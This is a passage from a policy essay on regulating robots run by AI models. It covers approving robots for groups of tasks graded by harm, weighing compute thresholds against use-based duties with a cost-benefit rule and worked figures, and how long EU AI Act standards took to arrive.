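Approval by use also gets harder as the number of uses grows. A regulator can define freeway driving, but a household robot might fry an egg, bathe a dog and carry a toddler upstairs in one morning. Approving each task separately would be slow, and approving the robot for "housework" would hardly restrict it. A workable compromise might be to approve tasks in broad groups, based on how much harm a mistake could do. A robot could then be allowed to fold laundry in any home years before it could use a stove unsupervised.

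This seems a better basis than compute for duties related to accidents. It is less useful for a general model whose developer sells no robots but whose customers connect it to thousands of them. Only the developer can fix a fault in the model's reasoning everywhere at once, and a training compute threshold is still an easy way to identify that developer.

### Preparing and imposing duties

A rough estimate of the compute a robot needs can justify some government actions but not others. On a simple view, a duty is worth imposing if *p* × *H* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that a model has the worrying ability, *H* is the harm the duty would prevent if the model has it, and *c* is what the duty costs. If *H* is $100 million, a notification that costs $50,000 is worth requiring when *p* is above 0.05%, but a $20 million safety programme only when *p* is above 20%.

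The previous section used an invented range of 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP for the threshold at which robots become competent. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, and compute is all that matters, *p* passes 0.05% almost as soon as a model enters the range, but doesn't pass 20% until about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Uncertainty about the range hardly affects the case for notification, but it greatly affects the case for the expensive duty, because moving the whole range by one order of magnitude changes the trigger tenfold. Nobody can defend a particular number for that duty on present evidence, so a legislator would do better to base the duty on tests or on use.

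A government can prepare before any model crosses a compute threshold by paying for timed tests, collecting accident reports and hiring people who understand robots. It loses little if the robots arrive late. The AI Act's history suggests starting early. The European Parliament's *AI Act* gives a timeline from the Commission's proposal in 2021 to full effect in August 2028. The Commission asked for technical standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, the standards bodies missed two deadlines, and the first standard came out in October 2026. If new rules again took seven years, a government that started today would have them in late 2033. In the previous section's example, a competent robot could arrive as early as late 2029 if a specialised model runs it, four years before those rules.
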